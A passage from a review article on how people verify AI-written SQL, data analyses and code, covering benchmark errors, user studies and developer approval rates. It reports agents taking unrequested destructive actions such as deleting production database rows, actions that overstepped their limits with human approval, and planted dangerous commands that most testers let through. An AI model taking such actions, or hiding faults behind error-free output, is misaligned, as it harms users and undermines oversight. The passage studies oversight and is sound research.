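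Wrong answers took longer than right ones, 456 seconds against 374 with the assistant and 662 against 613 by hand, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people had accepted queries hastily. The timeouts don't explain this, since that participant spent only four to seven minutes on each task. On the Adam question, the assistant's users took about as long as the people working by hand (276 seconds against 270), and four of the assistant's users still submitted the wrong pattern.

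This is decent evidence against haste, although slow wrong answers may partly reflect task difficulty, since hard tasks take longer and produce more errors. It isn't evidence against over-reliance in general. Someone can puzzle over a query for seven minutes, fail to find the fault and accept it anyway, much as some of Liu and colleagues' participants hesitated over false statements and then used them.

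Ipeirotis and Zheng propose a test that would settle most of this. Researchers would insert queries that run but answer the wrong question, then count how many the users of each interface catch. Because the researchers would choose the errors, a weak model's mistakes could no longer be mistaken for weak checking by users. Ipeirotis and Zheng also propose logging every step from the first generated query to the final one, so that researchers could tell whether users missed an error, noticed it but couldn't fix it, or introduced it themselves. If the assistant's users caught as many planted errors as users of the other interfaces, moving the work to the checking stage would have done no harm.

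A further variation could test why the check is weak by having only half of the assistant's users browse the tables before seeing the query. If they caught more planted errors than the other half, that would be good evidence that skipping the exploration weakens the check.

### How accurate text-to-SQL is in late 2026

Text-to-SQL has improved a lot since GPT-4o. The usual measure is execution accuracy, the share of a model's queries that return the same results as the reference queries when run on the same database. On the BIRD benchmark, database engineers and students scored 92.96%.

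In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 led the public BIRD leaderboard with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. By late August the top score was 82%, up from just under 70% in 2024, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, report. They also trained their own model and tested it on a part of BIRD whose reference queries experts had corrected. It scored 91.37% with one attempt per question. When it wrote 16 queries and took the most common result, it reached 92.97%, level with the human score. (The human score comes from the original BIRD study, so the people and the model didn't face identical tests.)

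General-purpose models do nearly as well. In Sarı's test without BIRD's hints, Claude Opus 5.5 got 87.8% right and Claude Fable 5.2 got 86.4%. These scores leave out questions where the model chose the wrong database or the reference query seemed broken.

Spider 2.0 uses larger databases, often with more than 1,000 columns. On its Snowflake version, an agent built on GPT-4o scored 12.98%, while the top entry on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard scored 90.31%.

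Scores are far lower when the model has to find a company's own rules. In *EntSQL* (2026), the business knowledge needed to answer is in long company documents, and the best system averaged 15.9%. Systems did better when they were given just the relevant passage, so much of the difficulty is in finding the rule. *Argo-Bench* (2026) simulates a company with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. Its 210 tasks also require action, such as banning fraudulent accounts or issuing back pay. The best of 14 models scored at least 95 out of 100 on only 34.8% of them. An analyst's everyday questions are probably between BIRD and these two in difficulty, depending on how well the company documents its data.

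### Errors in the benchmarks' own answers

These scores depend on the reference queries being right, and in BIRD many aren't. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had SQL experts review 498 BIRD questions with the help of an AI agent, and found errors in 263 (52.8%). Some questions were ambiguous, and some reference queries were wrong. For example, one question asks for enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a "K-12" column, which includes kindergarten.

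When the reference query is wrong, a model that correctly leaves out kindergarten loses the point, and one that makes the same mistake as the reference gains it. Jin and Zhu corrected the 48 faulty questions in a random sample of 100 from BIRD and retested 16 systems. On average, a system gained 16.4 questions and lost 8.0, a net gain of about eight points, but the effect varied widely. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the former leader fell to seventh. Someone who had chosen an assistant from the original ranking could easily have chosen a weaker one.

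A wrong query can pass a check against a correct reference query. Zhu and colleagues describe a question about how much a customer spends on an average order. The model averaged item prices instead of order totals, but still got the right number because each of this customer's orders contained exactly one item. The query would return the wrong average if an order contained more than one item.

Strict grading also rejects useful answers, for example when they include an extra column. Sarı found that Claude Sonnet 5 matched the reference result on 31.1% of questions. When a jury of other AI models reviewed the misses, the score rose to 71.0%. More than half of the increase came from answers that the jury judged equivalent to the reference, and the rest came from questions where it rejected the reference. No independent person has checked the jury's verdicts, so 71.0% is an estimate too.

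Spider 2.0 has a similar problem. Jin and Zhu found errors in 76 of the 121 questions whose reference queries were public. The benchmark's makers updated those queries in October 2025, after the audit, so it's unclear how much the errors affect the current score of 90.31%.

Models trained on faulty answers can also learn to repeat the errors. The answers to BIRD's training questions often leave out `DISTINCT`, the SQL keyword that makes a query count each item only once. *ReViSQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that this made models less likely to use the keyword and accounted for 23% of their failures in testing. Leaving it out can cause the kind of double counting that inflated the shipment total earlier.

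Ipeirotis and Zheng took the 12 questions in their experiment from the same training set, where more than half of a large sample of reference queries were wrong, so they checked all 12 by hand. Besides the Adam discrepancy, they found that they had graded one task against the reference query for a different question. Correcting this changed nine marks from wrong to right, seven of them for people working by hand, so the uncorrected grades would have hidden part of the accuracy gap.

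### Why fewer errors don't show that users catch them

If a current model gets 12 queries in 100 wrong, its users can accept at most 12 wrong ones, even if they check nothing. That is an improvement on an assistant whose users ended up with half of their answers wrong. But the benchmarks test the model without users, so they don't measure how many errors analysts catch. Analysts in one office might catch nine of the 12 errors and end up with 97% correct answers, while analysts in another, using the same model, might catch none and end up with 88%.

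The remaining mistakes also tend to produce no error message. In Sarı's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite missed 346 questions, and the query failed to run in only five of those cases. The jury classed 105 of the others as genuine mistakes by the model. Assistants that retry failed queries, as OpenAI's does, remove only the errors that stop a query from running, so users still have to catch the rest.

Software can also catch some silent errors. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) had a separate model judge each query without seeing the reference. One method translates the SQL back into ordinary language and compares it with the original question. Another creates a tiny database, determines the expected answer, and checks whether the query returns it. Together the methods flagged 64% of a leading system's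 errors. The assistant could then decline to answer instead of returning a wrong number.

On those figures, if a model got 12 queries in 100 wrong, about four of the errors would still get through the automatic check. An analyst would see one roughly every 25 queries and would have to notice it among two dozen correct queries that look much the same.

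## How marketing staff and scientists check analyses they did not write

The analysts in the SQL experiment could read the query they were checking. Marketing managers who ask an assistant to analyse their sales usually can't read its code, so they must judge the analysis from a plain-language description. Scientists can often read the code but may not know what the right result looks like.

### Marketing professionals and eight flawed analyses

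Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people in marketing and sales find mistakes in an analysis from a description alone. They recruited ten people who used marketing data at work at least once a month but had never worked as programmers or data scientists. Each person judged eight analyses of the same data, 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for a hypothetical TV company.

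Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, wrote and ran the code, then described its methods and results. Virk and Liu hid the code from participants and corrected any description that didn't match it. Participants could therefore trust the description of what the AI had done, but every analysis had at least one flaw in its approach.

Virk and Liu tried hard to make participants careful. They put a highlighted note on every task warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. They had participants restate the AI's methods in their own words and then list any shortcomings. They also paid the three who did best a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

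Participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and for many flaws, only one person out of ten noticed them. Nobody noticed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu classed as safety-critical, meaning they could lead directly to a bad decision.

In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants pointed out that testing one price can't show which price is best, though noticing this requires no knowledge of statistics.

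In another task, the AI's explanation of why sales jumped on certain dates left out holidays. Most participants missed the omission, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge. Virk and Liu didn't class this flaw as safety-critical, but a manager who attributes a holiday peak to an advert could easily overspend on the next advert.

The description mentions the lone price but not the holidays. Virk and Liu noticed more generally that people flagged faulty steps more often than missing ones. In a third task, the AI looked for the mix of marketing activity that would maximize sales, but it considered only levels that the company had already tried, so it couldn't recommend spending more on advertising than ever before. All ten participants missed that restriction.

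### Inability as well as unwillingness

Some participants tried to find mistakes and couldn't. One objected that the AI should have used more of the data for testing its model than for training it. The AI had used 80% for training and 20% for testing, a common split, so the objection was wrong.

The same analysis measured the model's accuracy by its mean squared error, which was about 133,936,095. This figure is hard to interpret because it is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. The description left out its square root, about 11,600, which gives the typical size of an error in ordinary sales units and which a manager could compare with a normal week's sales. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The criticism was fair, and the officer could not have judged whether the model was any good even by checking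 carefully.

Participants also seemed unwilling at times to look for flaws. Some found nothing wrong and said they were satisfied, and others wanted charts and recommendations instead of methods. The bonus was small and only three people could win it, so a manager whose own budget was at stake might have found more. Still, participants could handle some technical material, since nearly three quarters of the flaws they found involved technical content.

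Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 people and newly generated analyses for the same eight tasks. Each person saw four analyses set out in clear steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each step, such as other ways of measuring the model's error.

| How the analysis appeared | People who noticed that the AI tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
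| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Nearly everyone who saw the clear steps noticed the single price. This suggests that many of those who missed it in the first survey had the common sense to notice it but didn't spot the AI's decision in a paragraph of unfamiliar methods. The alternatives may have made the decision hard to spot again, and two participants called them too technical.

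These groups are very small. If the alternatives made no difference, a gap as large as 8 of 9 against 4 of 9 would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Clear steps alone helped substantially only with the price flaw. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have made people think harder in general, but treat this as early evidence.

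A current model would probably test the whole price range and mention holidays. Managers would then have fewer errors to find, but they would be no better at finding them. Outside a study, managers also don't get a warning on every analysis, which probably makes them less alert. But they know their own company's sales much better than a hypothetical company's.

### Professional analysts who could see the code and the data

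An earlier study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023), gave participants much more information for checking analyses. It recruited 22 people with data analysis experience at a large software company, including data scientists, software engineers and program managers. Each reviewed one to four analyses from Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data analysis tool at the time. They could read the AI's explanation and its Python code, and sort and filter every table from the original data to the final result.

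In 41 of the 52 checks the researchers recorded, the participant began by reading the explanation or code to find out what the AI had done. On 31 occasions, a participant suspected a problem but wasn't yet sure, and on 17 of these they turned to the data next.

Some errors are much easier to see in the data than in the procedure. When asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, the AI left out everything sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". It had selected the products whose brand is "Nivea", which sounds right. One participant found the mistake by noticing the second brand name in the tables.

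Starting with the procedure can also shape what people expect to see in the data. Another question asked how many of the items bought in November had been returned. The AI counted every returned unit, but the question was about distinct products, so three returned units of one product should have counted once. One participant worked out from the AI's explanation and code what the result should look like and accepted the table when it matched, although the match could show only that the code did what the explanation described.

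Gu and colleagues don't report how many errors people caught, but they list the stages of every check, which allows a rough estimate:

| | Checks | Checks in which the participant suspected a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong analyses | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| Correct analyses | 13 | 6 (46%) |

In the other 11 checks of wrong analyses, the participant never suspected anything. One of these ended without a verdict, so participants probably accepted at least ten of the 39 wrong analyses, or about a quarter. The true share may be higher, because participants who suspected a problem could have suspected the wrong thing or dismissed a correct suspicion. The conditions were also favourable for catching errors, because the practice task contained an error to make participants wary and the researchers let them work at their own pace.

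Participants didn't need to know Python to follow the procedure. One who had never used it worked out how to answer the question in SQL and compared those steps with the AI's. Others relied on general knowledge. One participant saw *Jurassic World* in a list that should have contained only Bollywood films, and another thought that 2,800 flights a day to one city "felt like a lot". Such checks are quick, but they work only when the error produces a result that looks odd. Participants also tended to notice errors sooner when the AI stated its assumptions, such as what a column in a table of hotel rankings meant.

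### How scientists check AI-written code

Scientists who program can see both the code and the data, but many report only light checks. In the summer of 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers, nearly all in the United States, to describe one recent task they had done with an AI tool and how they decided the output was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 506 were clear enough to classify. The most common tasks were preparing data, making charts, debugging, mathematical or scientific computing, and statistical analysis.

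| Check | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Looking at its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart | 16.2% |
| Using domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Using automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asking another person to check | 2.0% |

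Respondents may have left out checks they made, or exaggerated their diligence. But if their accounts are roughly right, many scientists rely on a check that can't catch errors that produce no message. Running the code was the only check mentioned in 26 of the 121 accounts about preparing data and 31 of the 88 about debugging. When an error message disappears, the AI may have fixed the fault, or it may have changed the analysis so that the fault no longer triggers a message.

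Whether a light check is enough depends on the task. A scientist who asks for thicker lines on a chart can confirm the change by looking at the chart, but that won't reliably show whether the code dropped some of the data before drawing the lines.

One respondent had a better method for data work: making two small files with obvious answers and running the code on them. This would also expose the doubled refund in the online shop's revenue query, because the right answer for a single order is easy to work out by hand.

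O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between scientist and AI. Comparing the output with published work, a known result, a hand calculation or a colleague's opinion does this, at least in part. The 506 accounts contain 99 mentions of these four checks, so at most about a fifth of the accounts mention any of them.

Years of programming experience had almost no correlation with the number of checks people reported (−0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). People who reported more checks also weren't more confident in their evaluation of the output (0.05). That confidence rose with their trust in the tool (0.33) and with their confidence that they could do the task alone (0.30). A scientist who is sure that the code is right may therefore simply trust ChatGPT, so a colleague should ask what they checked instead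 of how sure they are.

Few of these respondents used coding agents. Seven named Claude Code as their main tool, while 312 named ChatGPT. Coding agents give scientists much more code to check, and *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the bottleneck seems to be shifting from writing code to verifying it.

### How many planted errors scientists catch

A small experiment from November 2026 gives a first estimate of how many errors scientists miss, which the survey can't show. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, had their AI research agent produce a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. They then altered the paper so that it misrepresented results in the agent's code or logs, and gave eight scientists up to an hour each to find the errors.

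Four scientists had only the paper and the code. Together they reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The other four also had an "audit agent", an AI system that could search the research agent's complete records. They reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors, and found an average of 3.5 different planted errors each.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the people working without the audit agent, because they didn't have the research agent's logs, and some of the planted errors may have contradicted only the logs. Their other 20 findings may also have included real weaknesses in the paper. Still, the four scientists found only one planted error in up to an hour each. That is a very poor result, and it suggests that having the code helps little when there is far more of it than anyone can read.

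The scientists with the audit agent found more errors, but they also had to check the agent itself, a second AI system. One scientist disputed an error the agent had flagged and got the agent to withdraw the claim by pointing to evidence in a figure. A less careful reader might have reported the error as real.

Reviewers miss most planted errors in ordinary scientific papers too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes three trials of peer review:

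| Reviewers | Planted errors | Average found |
|---|---|---|
| 221 | 8 | 2 |
| 203 | 10 | about a third |
| 522 | 9 | 2.6 |

In the trial with 203 reviewers, 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Checking someone else's analysis from a finished paper is hard whoever wrote it, so missing errors doesn't show that people trust AI too much. AI makes the problem bigger by producing many more analyses to check.

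### The data assistant at European XFEL

European XFEL, a research facility near Hamburg, is testing an assistant for scientists who know their own field but not the local software. Visiting scientists use its X-ray pulses to study matter and may then spend months analysing the data, which can total petabytes. The instructions they need are scattered across manuals, code repositories, technical reports and publications.

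Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026) built two prototypes in *From Overload to Insights*. The first could search only the documentation of one software library, which scientists use to load experimental data. It produced a notebook, which combines code with its results, but some of the code called the library incorrectly and wouldn't run.

The second prototype added much more context. It combined an existing coding agent, Kilo Code, with the facility's documentation, repositories on GitHub and GitLab, web search and the scientist's notebook. It could also run code on the facility's computing cluster, where the experimental data is stored.

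The agent has instructions to break a request into goals that it can verify. Before it starts, it shows a checklist of steps that the scientist can inspect and change. It then asks which computing environment to use, writes the code, runs it on the cluster, checks for error messages and revises the code until there are none. The researchers had to insist on this procedure because the agent otherwise tested its code in a separate sandbox without access to the data.

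Like the retry loop in OpenAI's data agent, this would probably fix an incorrect library call but miss code that runs without errors and leaves out half of the X-ray pulses.

In April 2026, Fuchs and colleagues tested the second prototype in 13 one-hour sessions, each with one staff member. Eight participants worked in data or computer science and five in photon science, and they brought their own tasks, such as plotting data or preparing jobs for the cluster. The participants liked the code and the search results. But two of them were managers who also co-authored the paper, and the researchers kept changing the prototype during and between sessions. The researchers didn't count the errors in the prototype's code or how many the participants noticed.

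Restrictions at the facility also kept visiting scientists out of the tests, and these visitors may be worse than staff at spotting some mistakes. Staff noticed that the agent missed details of the local libraries when the documentation was incomplete. A visitor who has never used those libraries would be much less likely to notice.

### What the facility's staff wanted to control

Fuchs and colleagues report that participants wanted the agent to cite its sources so that they could check whether a document supported its advice. Participants also valued the checklist and the chance to step in, and they were willing to rely on the agent when it offered these features. This is evidence about trust, but the sessions didn't test whether a citation or checklist helped anyone catch a mistake.

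In the early sessions, the agent often asked for approval, sometimes just to read files. The researchers concluded that it should ask before it edits or runs code, but not before it reads, so that people save their attention for important decisions. They also recommended that the agent never fill in a default value when the user is supposed to supply one. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, picks a date range if the user doesn't answer its question.

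Written instructions weren't enough to enforce such rules, because the agent's behavior varied with the language model, the wording and how much reasoning the model did. The researchers therefore recommend hooks, which are ordinary code that runs at fixed points and can, for example, block an action. A scientist who counts on the agent to ask before running code needs that guarantee, because an agent that asks only some of the time may be worse than one that never asks.

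### Matching the check to the reviewer's knowledge

Marketing staff and scientists each have some of the knowledge they need to check these analyses, but different errors take different knowledge to catch. The gene error below comes from a biologist's project using the research agent that Queen and colleagues built.

| Error | Where a reviewer could see it | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
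| Testing one price instead of a range | The explanation | What the question asked |
| Ignoring holidays | Nowhere, because the step is missing | What drives sales |
| Leaving out "Nivea Men" | The original data | How to search the brand column |
| Treating genes as related because their names start with the same letters | The code | How to read code, and some genetics |

In that project, the agent needed to identify paralogs, genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene whose name began with "CD" counted as one family. Most biologists would immediately reject that rule if they read it in plain English. But it was written in code, and it was discovered only in a later audit, after it had compromised the conclusions of that round of research.

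Marketing staff know about holidays and prices, but they can use that knowledge to check only the decisions that the explanation mentions or that they think to ask about. Professional analysts can also search the data, and those who know SQL can follow much of the code. The facility's staff know which library functions to expect, while a visiting physicist may only be able to judge whether the final chart looks physically sensible. When people can't check anything else, they tend to judge the result by whether it looks plausible, and results with silent errors usually look plausible.

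Two people with different knowledge could catch more of these errors than either could alone. A marketing manager could check that the analysis answers the right question and accounts for holidays, while an analyst checks which rows of data it includes. The survey of scientists suggests this is rare, since only ten of the 506 accounts mention asking anyone else to check the work.

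## How often developers approve plans, commands and code in daily use

Programmers who use coding agents may approve a plan first, then individual commands, and then the code, whereas marketing staff and scientists mostly judge an analysis once it is finished. Software companies log these decisions for a very large number of real tasks, but most of the resulting figures are only approval rates.

### From plan to merged code at Atlassian

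Atlassian makes Jira, a program in which software teams record each piece of work as an "issue". In July 2024 it began giving its own engineers HULA, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and planned and wrote the code for an issue. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The engineer picked an issue and a repository, and HULA listed the files to change. It then wrote a plan with the changes for each file, such as "Add tests for the add_subfigure method". The engineer could correct the list of files, edit the plan or ask for a new one, and HULA wrote code only after the engineer approved the plan. The engineer then reviewed the code and could turn it into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code.

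By mid-September 2024, 2,600 staff had access. Over two months, engineers used HULA on 663 issues:

| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged the code | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only 56 of the 433 approved plans (13%) led to merged code. Most of the others ended once HULA had written the code: engineers opened no pull request for 281 of the 376 issues that got that far. (Some may have finished the work by hand from HULA's code, which this count could miss.)

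These engineers risked little by approving a doubtful plan, because they could throw away any bad code HULA then wrote. Approving the plan and waiting to see the code was therefore often reasonable delegation. The 94 plans without approval include both rejections and cases where the engineer stopped at that point.

Engineers thought less of the plans than the approval rate suggests. In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA up to the code stage, 71% agreed that it found relevant files. Only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue, and 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have done the work themselves. The survey asked about HULA in general rather than individual plans, but engineers probably approved many plans they didn't rate highly.

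Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also tested HULA without human help on 369 finished issues from Atlassian's own projects. For only 15% of the issues, it named exactly the files that the original developers had changed. If the file lists in daily use matched as rarely, then by the earlier formula the engineers approved at least 79% of the plans with an imperfect list. The true figure is probably lower, because engineers chose which issues to try and could fix the list before approving. A plan can also differ from the original developer's solution and still work.

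These results are more than two years old, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, so plans are almost certainly better now. The habit of approving first and judging later may have changed less. Developers have little reason to examine a plan closely if an agent can produce the code quickly and they intend to judge that instead.

### Why Claude Code users reject more plans than commands

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

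Users may reject a plan because they found an error, but also because they changed their mind or want the same work in a different order. Suppose a developer starts 100 tasks, rejects 39% of the plans in every round, and asks for new versions until satisfied. They will see about 164 plans and reject 64, but every task will end with an approved plan. Atlassian counted by task, which would put this developer's approval rate at 100%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it treats revised plans, so Claude Code's 61% and HULA's 82% aren't comparable.

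Users could also produce both of Anthropic's figures, for plans and for prompts, while reading plans no more carefully than commands, because a plan contains many decisions and one bad step is enough to reject it. If the decisions are independent, someone who objected to 3% of them would reject about 39% of plans that contained 16 decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

There are still good reasons to think that people engage more with plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different approval requests show the user. Plans and previews of file changes give the most information, while most prompts in commercial products show only one line of raw command text. That line may not reveal what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script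 contains. To judge that prompt properly, a user would have to open the script.

Developers also seem to care more about the decisions in a plan than about individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to edit and which commands to run. A prompt to approve a single command is mostly an interruption for someone who has already left those choices to the assistant.

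Many users no longer see most of these prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval. About 43% had a rule for a program such as Python, which can run almost anything, so in practice the rule exempts nearly every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

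The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out people who turned prompts off because they were tired of them, which probably makes users look more careful than they are. It also leaves out many routine commands that users have exempted, so the remaining prompts should, if anything, deserve slightly more thought than average.

The 97% and 61% figures don't measure how many proposals people read. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who kept getting similar requests said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click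 something", which defeats the purpose of working faster.

If a developer clicks "allow" 50 times because a deadline is near, a tool that learns from past decisions could wrongly take this as a standing preference. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals that way.

They also cite an earlier figure for Claude Code, in which users approved 93% of prompts. The share of rejected prompts has since fallen from 7% to 3%, which may be because users are less careful or because fewer commands are worth rejecting.

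### How many testers stopped a dangerous command

A very high approval rate would be harmless if people approved routine commands but stopped at dangerous ones. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (76.6%) said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic checked whether people approve dangerous commands. A research company recruited the testers, who knew the experiment only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the company recorded each tester's choice.

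Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This is a fairly good measure of over-reliance because a tester who read the prompt should have been able to see the danger, and because each tester met only one bad command among many harmless ones, much as in ordinary work.

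The fall from 17% to 5% probably reflects fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw the dangerous command only once, either early or late in the session. The testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly and would have done badly at the start too. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random.

The 13.6% may also underestimate how often developers catch a dangerous command in daily use. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete six months of work. On the other hand, most testers approved the command even though they knew they were being evaluated. The experiment covers only one kind of error, a dangerous command that is visible in the prompt. A missing step in a plan or a doubled refund in a query takes some thought to find. People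 who click through commands might still read plans carefully.

Anthropic published the result in the article that announced and defended a change to its product. The article gives no examples of the commands, so other researchers can't judge how obvious the danger was. Salerno and colleagues summarize an experiment by Yan that is consistent with Anthropic's result, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. In most cases where the agent overstepped its limits, a person had explicitly approved the action.

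People also let harmful actions through in real work. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these actions users stopped, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

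In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check of each action the default for individual and team subscribers. The check blocked 89% of the commands planted in the experiment, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed.

### Reviewers who approve more of agents' code over time

The testers worked for a single session, but in *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for changes over months in how people review agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their data cover public projects from January to July 2025 and agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. The 400 people they studied had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The researchers compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

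The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The change looks larger when each reviewer's history is split into tenths:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Most of the remaining reviews left comments without a verdict, so a 30% approval rate here doesn't mean reviewers turned down 70% of the code. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

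Yu and colleagues consider habituation, workload and justified trust as explanations, and think habituation under a growing workload fits best. Their main evidence is the 22% fall in line comments, because they would expect reviewers with good reason to trust the agents to approve more but keep inspecting the code as closely. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.56.

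This argument is weaker than it sounds because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to question, so the number of comments doesn't measure how carefully they read the code. If the code improved, reviewers who still read every line would also approve more and comment less. The same correlation would therefore appear if their trust were justified.

The evidence on workload is also indirect. The median wait between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that reviewers had longer queues. But those hours include nights, meetings and other work, so they don't measure reading time. Reviewers weren't clearly more likely to approve after a longer wait.

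To compare agents' code with human-written code, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025 the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human-written code. By June the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1% and the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient about all code.

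But the comparison can't show whether the agents' code deserved the extra approvals. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and developers probably learned which tasks to give the agents and how to describe them. If developers also kept the harder work for themselves, approval of agents' code would rise and approval of human-written code would fall, even if reviewers were as careful as before.

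Yu and colleagues tried to rule out some of this. The median size of agents' pull requests hardly changed, so reviewers weren't getting smaller changes, but those changes could still have contained fewer mistakes. In their statistical model, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the date. However, both increase together for any one reviewer, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the model can't separate their effects well.

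The data include no measure of the code's quality. Suppose the share of agents' pull requests that deserved approval rose from 30% to 37%. A perfect reviewer's approval rate would then rise by almost exactly as much as Yu and colleagues found. If the share stayed at 30%, the extra approvals would mostly be mistakes. Counting the defects found after the code was merged would help considerably in distinguishing these cases.

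A follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), somewhat weakens the case for habituation. The researchers analysed the wording of 10,104 line comments from the same reviews, expecting tired reviewers to write vaguer comments. Reviewers did write fewer comments, but the comments didn't get shorter, and four measures of how informative they were, including how often they referred to specific code or asked for an action, showed no steady decline.

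The follow-up did find that each reviewer's comments changed over time, as measured by a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. But reviewers changed in different directions, and the changes could reflect new habits or just new kinds of work. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a project that waited for comments to become less technical would probably notice the change in approval too late.

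The follow-up describes the rise in approval as small. The average shift was about a quarter of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the shifts varied between reviewers. The follow-up uses the same reviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the rise, and it has no data on defects either. The two papers are good evidence that these reviewers approved more of agents' code as they saw more of it, but only weak evidence that they approved more bad code.

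### Experienced developers who control the design

A study from the following months found that developers supervised agents much more closely. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use coding agents and surveyed 99 others. ("Vibe coding" means accepting an agent's code without reading it carefully.) Everyone in both groups had at least three years of professional experience. The 13 worked on their own tasks for about 45 minutes, sharing their screens and thinking aloud.

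Eleven of the 13 developers were building new features, and all 11 controlled the design. Nine wrote the plan themselves, and two had the agent draft one and then revised it. Two developers had plans with more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The 13 developers had the agent carry out an average of 2.1 steps per prompt and checked the result before going on.

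Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every code change the agent made. Three others, all working on unfamiliar tasks, watched what the program did but didn't necessarily read the code. Two of those three refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last developer used the agent to explain an unfamiliar codebase and changed the code himself.

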